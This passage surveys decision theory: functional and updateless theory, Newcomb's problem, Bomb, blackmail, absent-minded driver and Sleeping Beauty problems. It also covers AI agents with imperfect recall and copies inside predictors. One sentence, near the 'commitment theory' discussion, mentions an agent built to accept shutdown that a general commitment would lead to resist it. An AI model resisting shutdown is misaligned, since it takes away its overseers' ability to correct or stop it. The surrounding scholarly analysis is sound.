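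Functional theory agrees with evidential theory here only because the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill points out that a predictor could instead use nationality, if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box. On the most natural reading of functional theory, the prediction would then only correlate with the agent's choice, so the agent should treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes.

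The theories also disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1 million. Under evidential theory, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Under causal and functional theory, it should smoke, since abstaining can't remove a lesion. Some versions of evidential theory also favor smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents following those versions take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

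In a further variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The standard verdicts are:

| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor models the agent | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Predictor goes by nationality | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
| Both boxes are transparent | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
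| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news", or recommending that agents seek good signs rather than good results. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein accept the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, because other theories without that fault also recommend taking one box.

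In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends Newcomb's problem against the common charge that it is science fiction. He argues that a predictor could be more than 50.05% accurate using statistical patterns in ordinary information about people, and that people who face such a predictor should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation has the same experiences as the person, she can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the money to appear. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the original to get the money. One-boxing then has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

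Neal considers simulating a person far-fetched, but simulating a program only requires running it. A program that follows causal decision theory could therefore have an ordinary causal reason to one-box that a person lacks, if it takes seriously the possibility that it is the predictor's test run.

### Choosing a policy before looking

If we judge only the act, an agent that sees $1 million in a transparent box B and still leaves box A behind gives up $1,000 and gets nothing in return. But its policy of leaving box A does well, because a predictor who expects the agent to take both boxes will usually leave box B empty. Ex ante evaluation judges a choice by how well the policy behind it can be expected to do before the agent observes anything.

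The programmer Wei Dai built what is now called updateless decision theory on this idea. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs the algorithm at one or more points. The algorithm gives the same output wherever it receives X, including inside a predictor's computer, so it should choose the output that makes the whole universe go best by its own preferences.

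In this first version, the algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose a predictor will award a prize if the program's answer to "red" would differ from its answer to "blue". A program that considers one input at a time has no reason to prefer either answer, so it may give the same answer to both. Dai's revised version of 2010 avoids this by choosing a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every policy f, the agent computes

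EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent's program implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, and when it receives input X it returns f*(X). The probabilities in M stay the same whatever X turns out to be.

The agent still uses evidence, because the best policy usually depends on it. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The program has to give the probability that the next ball is red, and more accurate answers score better on average. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is removed, as an agent that conditionalizes would. The two agents differ only when an act in one situation affects what happens in another.

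The standard case of this kind is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she is asking for the money.

If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays, as it would with any predictor that is more than 50.5% accurate. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, notes that causal and evidential agents refuse when asked to pay after the toss, although they would have agreed if asked before it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the updateless agent as acting as if it were in both branches at once,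 so seeing tails doesn't reduce the weight it gives to the heads branch.

Meacham (2010) reached a similar idea in *Binding and Its Consequences* by studying agents that can't bind themselves to a plan. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Whichever other pieces she takes, each extra one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking, say, the first thousand pieces.

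Some defenders of standard theory say that it isn't at fault if the only agents who do badly are those who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this. Under what he calls a cohesive decision theory, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act from its initial standpoint, whether or not it had the chance to do so. In the mugging, the agent should therefore pay.

Cohesive theory has causal and evidential versions, and neither is stated in terms of programs or functions. Suppose someone studied a program equivalent to the agent's, then filled the boxes before the agent existed. If the agent reasons causally from its own first moment, it takes both boxes, because no commitment it could have made would have influenced what they contain. For Dai's agent, the prediction still depends on what the program outputs, so the agent takes one box.

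Both theories need a standpoint from which to judge policies, and that standpoint can be hard to specify. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. Someone who hadn't calculated the digit would favour paying, but someone who knew all of mathematics would see no point in it, because they would never have given the other digits any chance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists among UDT's open problems the lack of a workable way to ignore logical information.

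### The argument from success

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional theory mainly by its results. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Decision theory is about how agents can get what they value, so the better theory is the one whose followers get more of it.
2. The comparison should use only fair problems, in which results depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions.
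3. In fair problems, agents that follow functional theory do at least as well as those that follow causal or evidential theory, and sometimes much better.
4. So functional theory is the better theory of rational choice.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends the first premise by comparing decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who judge a drug by its effects rather than by deriving its merits from axioms. A thought experiment can test a choice in the same way, but the experimenter has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act and leaves the boxes alone, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the theory that agents follow, and lets the predictor respond, one-boxers do far better. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the results are:

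| Agent | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 (99% chance) | $0 (1% chance) | $990,000 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,001,000 (1% chance) | $1,000 (99% chance) | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes pays more than taking one whether the opaque box is full or empty, but two-boxers nearly always find it empty. The first premise assumes that the average payoff of each choice matters more than how the choices compare when the box's contents are held fixed, which causal theorists deny.

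The usual defence of two-boxing is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham grants that this is consistent but finds it unsatisfying as an explanation of why causal theorists end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a predictor could reward agents for following any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Unlike that predictor, which rewards a way of deciding, Newcomb's predictor rewards only a predicted act, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

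The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor who gives $1 million to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Like Newcomb's predictor, she responds to a predicted act, but she leaves one-boxers poorer than two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude her because they require results to depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. But Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair for a similar reason, since the result depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. He thinks that requirement favours functional theory only if one reads "depends" the way functional theory does.

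Bentham's Bulldog argues that evidential agents do best in the smoking lesion problem, since people who don't smoke are healthier on average. That comparison is misleading if it mixes people who have the lesion with people who don't. A population of only evidential agents would have the lesion at the same rate as any other, but would miss the pleasure of smoking.

A stronger case against the third premise comes from Dai's list of open problems. Updateless agents and a few causal agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, without knowing which kind of agent they face. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If 90% of the population is updateless and cooperates, the updateless agents average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so they have no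 incentive to become updateless.

The causal agents profit only because nobody can recognize them. If agents could read one another's programs, the updateless agents could cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, and they would then average 2.8 while the causal agents averaged 1. So the argument from success is much stronger for agents with readable programs than for people, whose intentions are easier to hide.

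### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's main counterexample is called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left, which contains a bomb, means burning slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

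Under both causal and evidential theory, the agent should pay the $100. Under functional theory, it should take Left, because a function that returns "Left" would almost certainly have led the predictor to leave the box empty. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that an agent certain of what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

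The comparison is very different before the prediction is made. A policy of taking Right costs $100. A policy of taking Left, even on seeing the bomb, is fatal only if the predictor errs. If the agent considers burning to death as bad as losing D dollars, the expected cost of the second policy is 10⁻²⁴ × D dollars, which is less than $100 if D is less than 10²⁶.

The decision theorist Abram Demski compares an agent that now regrets the policy to a gambler who accepted a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and complained that the bet was irrational. He also thinks a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to be in it. The description of Bomb does this by giving the error rate, and he thinks we should use that probability to evaluate the agent's policy.

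The comparison explains why the agent should have wanted to be the kind that takes Left, but it doesn't show that the agent should act on that policy now. A gambler who has lost usually can't take back the bet, whereas this agent can still save its life by paying $100.

Dai points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, any sensible agent would have taken Left. Seeing a bomb would then prove that the predictor had made an error, and updateless theory would also recommend Right. The theories give different recommendations only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

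The verdict also depends on extreme trust in the predictor. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that she is a fraud who planted a bomb regardless, and that the agent considers death as bad as losing $1 billion. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of $1,000, so updateless theory recommends Right. MacAskill's description rules out this possibility, but no real agent could be so sure of a stranger's accuracy, and our intuitions about the case may reflect that.

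Bentham's Bulldog offers a case with less extreme odds. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates each person. She wakes only those she expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. Her predictions are right 99.9% of the time. According to functional decision theory, a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg. People disposed to do this fare much better on average if waking is worth far more than a leg. But by then, cutting off the leg can't make anyone more likely to have woken up.

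Some defenders reply that an agent in such a case can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and that the agent knows she is. But a simulation without consciousness may predict her badly if consciousness affects how she decides. If it doesn't, the simulation will claim to be conscious as confidently as she does.

### Blackmail and impossible suppositions

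Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, uses a more familiar example. Someone threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay $1, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people they predict will refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding the threat isn't one of your options.

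Under functional theory, refusing is rational only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a policy of paying costs about $1, while a policy of refusing costs, on average, $1 million times the chance that the blackmailer threatens you by mistake. Refusing is therefore better only if that chance is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer demanded more money, refusing could be better even with a higher chance of a mistake.

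Readers objected to Schwarz that the situations in which refusing blackmail turns out badly are very improbable, and impossible if the blackmailer never errs. Schwarz replied that he meant a blackmailer who can err. He accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem, however they came to face it.

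Schwarz also describes a case where he can't see any sense in which functional agents do better. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children. One reader objected that the case requires an endless line of ancestors who all followed the theory, but it requires only a significant probability that the man's father did.

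Schwarz suggests designing agents with different goals instead of a different decision theory. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse blackmail, and blackmailers would leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in worlds like ours. They could arise more often for programs that other people can run.

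His other main objection, shared by MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog, is that functional theory is incomplete. If a function returns "one box" for a given input, then to suppose that it returns "two boxes" is to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In standard logic, anything follows from such a falsehood, including contradictions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions.

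This is less of a problem for an agent that is still calculating, because it doesn't yet know what its decision function will return. Demski points out that logical induction makes the supposition meaningful, but he concedes that so far it has produced only a kind of conditional probability, which brings the theory closer to evidential theory than its defenders want. He argues that causal theory has a similar problem, since an agent in a universe governed by mathematical laws must also suppose something impossible when it imagines acting otherwise. Schwarz rejects this because, in the usual versions of causal theory, an agent that imagines taking one box also imagines its decision function returning that choice.

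It is also unclear which other systems share an agent's function. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a different output from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, would imply a different output from its successor, Opus 4.7. MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people there read the sign in the opposite way, but not otherwise. A reader commenting on the 2026 essay replied that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could settle such questions in principle, and that the two calculators differ only in their labels.

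These problems are least serious when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program on exactly the input the agent will receive, because the predictor has then clearly computed the same function. They are most serious when the predictor relies on a rough model of the agent or on a related program, as people usually do when they predict one another.

MacAskill adds that as a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor, the theory must at some point switch abruptly from recommending two boxes to recommending one. Demski replies that every theory has such switches, because a tiny change can make a different option slightly better than the current best. That is true, but one-boxing and two-boxing differ greatly in value in Newcomb's problem, so an abrupt switch there could make a much larger difference to the agent.

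### Which act, or which agent

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. He reads causal and evidential decision theory as standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares usually seem to him to be asking what method an agent should follow. He says they are therefore "not playing the same game".

MacAskill proposes using causal theory to evaluate acts, dispositions and agents separately. Paying the blackmailer is then the right act, even though the right disposition is to refuse. This resembles Thorstad's view that a hotel guest can make an irrational booking by a rational method. MacAskill adds that the best method for a real agent would be a collection of rough rules that depends on its surroundings and computing power, and would not resemble any of the three theories.

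Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction more sharply, saying that decision theories concern what is rational, not how to program an AI. Demski replies that the answers for methods, policies and acts should agree, because the best method should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts. An agent that follows causal decision theory would often choose functional decision theory instead if it could pick a method for future problems, while an agent that already follows functional decision theory would keep it.

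This is some reason to doubt causal theory, but not a decisive one. A utilitarian can consistently believe that people produce more happiness when they don't try to maximize it, so a correct standard may imply that agents should use some other method. We therefore have to choose between two attractive principles: that a rational agent never does what it knows will make things worse, and that a correct theory of rationality never implies that agents should stop following it. In Bomb, functional theory violates the first principle and causal theory violates the second.

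The distinction doesn't remove every disagreement about what to build. Suppose a predictor filled the boxes last week after modelling how an engineer designs agents, and today she starts work on an agent that will make the choice. Under causal theory, she should build one that takes both boxes, since the prediction is in the past, but under functional theory she should build one that takes only box B, if the prediction depended on the same function that now guides her design.

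A proposal published online in July 2026 is meant to end the dispute by dropping the claim that functional verdicts are rational and renaming the subject "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that an agent does better if it can bind itself to refuse blackmail. Likewise, a person stranded in the desert does better if she can bind herself to pay a driver $1,000 in the city, when he will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay. Instead of making such commitments one by one, an agent can make a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed itself to. It will then make the choices that functional theory recommends, even in Bomb, while admitting that some of them are irrational at the time it makes them.

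This makes the norm depend on what the agent can do. Someone who never made the commitment has no reason to burn, and whether a human could keep it when facing a real bomb is a psychological question. A designer can write the commitment into a program, and a predictor who reads the program can check that it is there. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule could also give itself the commitment.

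A designer wouldn't always want this commitment. In Thornley's coin-toss case, it would make an agent that was built to accept shutdown stick to its earlier plan to resist it.

### Goals that refer to "me, here, now"

Dai suggests another reason why updateless verdicts look wrong to people. In the version of Bomb in which the simulation also sees a bomb, a selfish person might reason that she should take Right. If she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left will kill her.

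Her goal is indexical, meaning it refers to "me, here, now", so what she tries to protect depends on who and where she is. The utility function in updateless theory covers whole histories of the world and doesn't mark the agent's own place in them. If an agent with that utility function might be the simulation, it has a reason to choose Left, because that would keep the bomb out of the real agent's box and save the real agent $100. Dai says that updateless theory in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies.

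Suppose the predictor in the mugging finds out whether the agent would pay by running a simulation that is told the coin landed tails. On hearing "tails", the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the real agent. If it wants the real agent to have money in either case, paying is again worth $4,950, even according to causal decision theory. If it wants money only for itself, and a simulation can't spend any, paying is worth −$50. The two agents have the same evidence and decision theory, and differ only in what their goals are about.

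One reader objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that if she hasn't bound herself, it is rational for her to take Right, given her values. He didn't know how to answer her unless such values are mistaken. In his 2023 list, he describes indexical values as inconsistent on reflection, because a person who could change her values would have reason to get rid of them. He leaves open what humans should do about that.

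On this view, the right norm depends on what an agent's goals are about and how it ranks or combines them. That would help explain why philosophers who think about people and researchers who think about AI reach such different verdicts. It doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since a predictor might not use a simulation that the agent could mistake for itself. In that case, an agent that hears "tails" knows the coin landed tails, and even if it has no selfish goals, it has to decide whether the money it would have received on heads still counts.

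Dai sees no reason to build indexical values into an AI, so he thinks updateless theory is suitable for AIs in this respect. But a designer who rewards a program for what happens to that particular copy may unintentionally give it such values. That program would be in the same position as the selfish person in front of the bomb.

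## An agent that forgets or is copied

A program that might be a predictor's simulation doesn't know which instance of itself is choosing. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe more ordinary ways to get into this position. A driving assistant may have to judge a human driver's skill without being allowed to store any information about her. Users may run many copies of one program, none of which knows what the others have seen. Someone may test a program in simulation before deploying it, and the deployed program won't remember the test. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass add that it is unreasonable to expect software agents to remember everything, because of the memory this takes.

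An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. People forget too, but not according to fixed rules, whereas a designer can know exactly what a program will forget. For an agent with perfect recall, a plan that is best at the start stays best at every later step, so the agent can follow the plan or decide afresh each time and do equally well. With imperfect recall, deciding afresh can lead to different choices than following the plan.

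### Two identical junctions

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first junction, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0. The second junction leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither exit, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

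Suppose first that he can't randomize. He must either leave at every junction, for a payoff of 0, or never leave, for a payoff of 1, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to drop his plan. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he knew all along that he would reach a junction.

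He can do better by randomizing. If he drives on with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

U(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. Unlike in the standard theory, randomizing beats every definite plan, because the driver gets home only by acting differently on two occasions that he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing at the moment of action is strictly better only when an agent can meet the same decision twice in one run without knowing it, which they call absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar case in which a recommendation program runs on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If every copy makes the same definite choice, all the users see the same content and the designers learn very little.

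### Reconsidering at the junction

The driver starts with p, his probability of continuing at a junction, set to 2/3. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second in two-thirds of drives, so over three drives he reaches the first three times and the second twice, on average. When he is at a junction, he therefore assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first.

Suppose he now picks a new probability q of driving on, for this junction and any later one, and keeps his belief fixed at 3/5. His expected payoff is

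3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This reaches its maximum of 1.8 when q is 1/3, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. But a driver who reasons like this will do so at both junctions, and the payoff of driving on with probability 1/3 at each is only U(1/3) = 1.

The mistake is to hold the belief fixed while changing the plan. A driver who drives on two-thirds of the time should give probability 3/5 to being at the first junction, but one who drives on one-third of the time should give it 3/4. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the case violates Savage's condition that states be independent of acts, because whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver does at the first. If the belief is held fixed during reconsideration, the only plan the driver would not want to change is to drive on with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

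Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that there is no inconsistency between them. At a junction, the driver controls only what he does there. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction, whatever he does now, his options are:

| | At the first junction (3/5) | At the second junction (2/5) | Expected payoff |
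|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan always passes this test.

An indifferent driver may follow his plan, but his indifference gives him no reason to. If he instead drove on for certain, he would do so at both junctions and get 1. If he can't randomize, neither always leaving nor always driving on passes the test. When he expects to drive on at the other junction, he would rather leave at this one, and when he expects to leave there, he would rather drive on here.

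In a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember or recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out, as an updateless agent would. This approach gives the right payoff, but Dai concedes that it is unsatisfying as an account of belief because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers disagree about whether 3/5 is the right belief. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

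Halfers answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. The usual form of conditionalization doesn't settle the matter, because it covers learning what the world is like but not learning where one is in it.

Both answers extend to other cases. Thirding gives each moment a credence in proportion to how often the agent can expect to be in it:

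P(moment) = expected visits to that moment ÷ expected visits to all moments that look the same.

Under halving, the agent starts with the probabilities of complete courses of events. It rules out those in which it never reaches a moment like its present one, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, and divides each one's probability equally among the moments in it that match the present one.

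| Moment | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If the driver continues at each junction with probability p = 2/3, thirding assigns a probability of 3/5 to his being at the first junction. Halving assigns 2/3, which is the one-third chance that he leaves at the first junction plus half of the two-thirds chance that he reaches both.

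### Which beliefs go with which choices

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty the same bet every time she wakes. Bet A, from Piccione and Rubinstein, pays her $1.10 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. Bet B costs her $19 on heads and pays her $6 on tails. On tails she would take the bet twice, so on Sunday she can see that accepting A would lose her 45 cents on average and accepting B $3.50.

How the bets look on waking depends on her beliefs and on how she chooses. If she chooses causally, she counts only the bet in front of her. If she chooses evidentially, she assumes that she accepts on every waking if she accepts on this one. The expected gain from accepting is then:

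| Beliefs and choice rule | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding, causal | −$0.30 | −$2.33 |
| Halving, evidential | −$0.45 | −$3.50 |
| Halving, causal | +$0.05 | −$6.50 |
| Thirding, evidential | −$0.97 | +$1.67 |

Tails should count double, because she bets twice if the coin lands tails. A thirder doubles its weight by considering tails twice as likely as heads. An evidential decision theorist doubles the stakes, because she takes her choice as evidence that she will choose the same way both times. A causal halfer does neither, so she accepts bet A, while an evidential thirder does both and gives tails four times the weight of heads, so she accepts bet B.

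The evidential thirder's mistake can lead to a sure loss. On Sunday, the researchers offer her another bet that pays $17 on heads and costs $14 on tails, which anyone should accept for a fair coin. If she also accepts B on waking, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19 = −2) or tails (−14 + 6 + 6 = −2). *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes this Dutch book, which comes from a 2010 paper by the philosopher R. A. Briggs.

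Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer established the general pattern. Say that an agent can stick to a policy if, expecting to follow it everywhere else, it has no reason to depart from it here. As Tewolde and colleagues report, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that:

- An agent that combines halving with evidential choice can stick to any policy that is best ex ante.
- An agent that combines thirding with causal choice can stick to any policy that the evidential halfer can stick to.

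So the best plan holds under both of these combinations, but in the driver's case it fails under the other two. A causal halfer at a junction values leaving at 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 and driving on at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.67, so he drives on for certain. A reader of Dai's post worked out what happens if the driver chooses one probability for both junctions and lets his thirder belief change with it. The driver then chooses to drive on with a probability of about 0.53, which gives an expected payoff of 1.28, because he double-counts every drive that reaches both junctions.

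Neither result guarantees that an agent will find the best plan. In a simplified version of a game from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent presses one of three buttons, forgets, and presses again. It wins $5 if it presses left and then right, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder that expects to press the middle button both times can stick to that policy, which is worth $0, because changing only one press can't win anything. An evidential halfer would change both presses together and choose left or right at random, which is worth $1.25 on average.

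The evidential halfer can also stick to a worse plan if it can tell the occasions apart. Suppose an agent earns $2 for choosing blue both in the morning and in the evening, $1 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. By evening, it has forgotten its morning choice. If it expects its other choice to be red, it should choose red now, so it can end up earning $1 instead of $2.

A Dutch book or money pump in such cases is therefore evidence only against a combination of rules for belief and choice. An evidential halfer refuses bet A, so that bet doesn't show that halving is irrational. Nor does bet B show that evidential choice is irrational. Tewolde and colleagues show that if an agent never meets the same situation twice in one run, halving agrees with thirding, and the two combinations recommend the same choices. So in problems like these, without predictors, an agent with a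 good memory can decide what to believe without first picking a decision rule.

### How hard it is to find a good policy

A program can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem if the agent has perfect recall, but the task is NP-hard if the agent has imperfect recall. This means that an efficient method for the task would also solve many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

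One of Tewolde and colleagues' proofs uses a logic puzzle in which the solver has to decide whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition on a list. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game version, an agent faces a randomly chosen condition and labels its three variables true or false, one at a time. It wins if its labels meet the condition. The agent knows which variable it is labelling, but not which condition it is in or what it has already answered, so it has to follow the same rule for x wherever x appears. It can be sure of winning if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding a perfect plan is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

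Finding a policy that a causal thirder can stick to seems easier. These are exactly the policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, roughly meaning that no small change brings an immediate gain. A program can search for them by gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements used to train neural networks. The search is still hard in the worst case, though probably not NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues found stronger evidence of difficulty for policies that an evidential halfer can stick to, and they ask whether this favours the causal combination for some purposes. This is a weak reason to favour it, because a policy that is easy to find may be as poor as always pressing the middle button. Deciding whether there is a policy above a given value that a causal thirder can stick to is again NP-hard.

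A single forgetful agent always has a best plan, but a game between several may have no ordinary equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that an equilibrium always exists if each player treats only its present choice as under its control, as Aumann's driver does. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that giving one player perfect recall can leave every player worse off by an arbitrarily large factor.

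### Copies inside a predictor

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies these results to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is only 75% accurate because she tosses a coin to choose her method. On heads, she decides at random whether to put $1 million in the opaque box. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes that box alone. There is one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails, as with Beauty's wakings. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives it 1/4.

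With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, a causal agent with either belief takes one box, provided it wants the real agent to get the money. The two beliefs lead to different choices if the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $650,000. A causal thirder takes one box, because it expects one-boxing to gain 1/3 × $1,000,000, or about $333,000, and give up 2/3 × $400,000, or about $267,000. A causal halfer expects one-boxing to gain $250,000 and give up $300,000, so it takes both.

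Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent can treat every prediction this way, even when nobody runs a simulation. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. In one version, Theodora's choices depend on Dorothea's policy as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Six of the seven instances of Dorothea are then simulations, so Dorothea, as a thirder, gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

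Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and as a causal thirder she can stick to it. But she can also stick to always defecting, or to cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

The method works whenever the other party's behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's probabilities. It can fail if that behaviour jumps suddenly, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is above some threshold. In some such cases, no reasonable theory of what the agent should believe about where it is will reconcile causal choice with the best policy. Even where the method works, it is more convincing for programs that someone actually simulates. If a predictor uses a statistical formula, the method requires a causal agent to believe that it may be part of the predictor's calculation, and the main reason to believe this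 seems to be that the belief leads to good choices. Interest in these problems is now partly practical, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) presents algorithms and benchmarks for them.

### Whether the best plan is the right test

All these results use agreement with the best ex ante policy as the test of an agent's beliefs and choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that the ex ante standpoint suits AI agents and teams, which should consider how an action affects the value of the whole plan. This test is reasonable for a designer, who chooses a program before it runs. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that it is the wrong test of what an agent should believe and do once it is in the situation.

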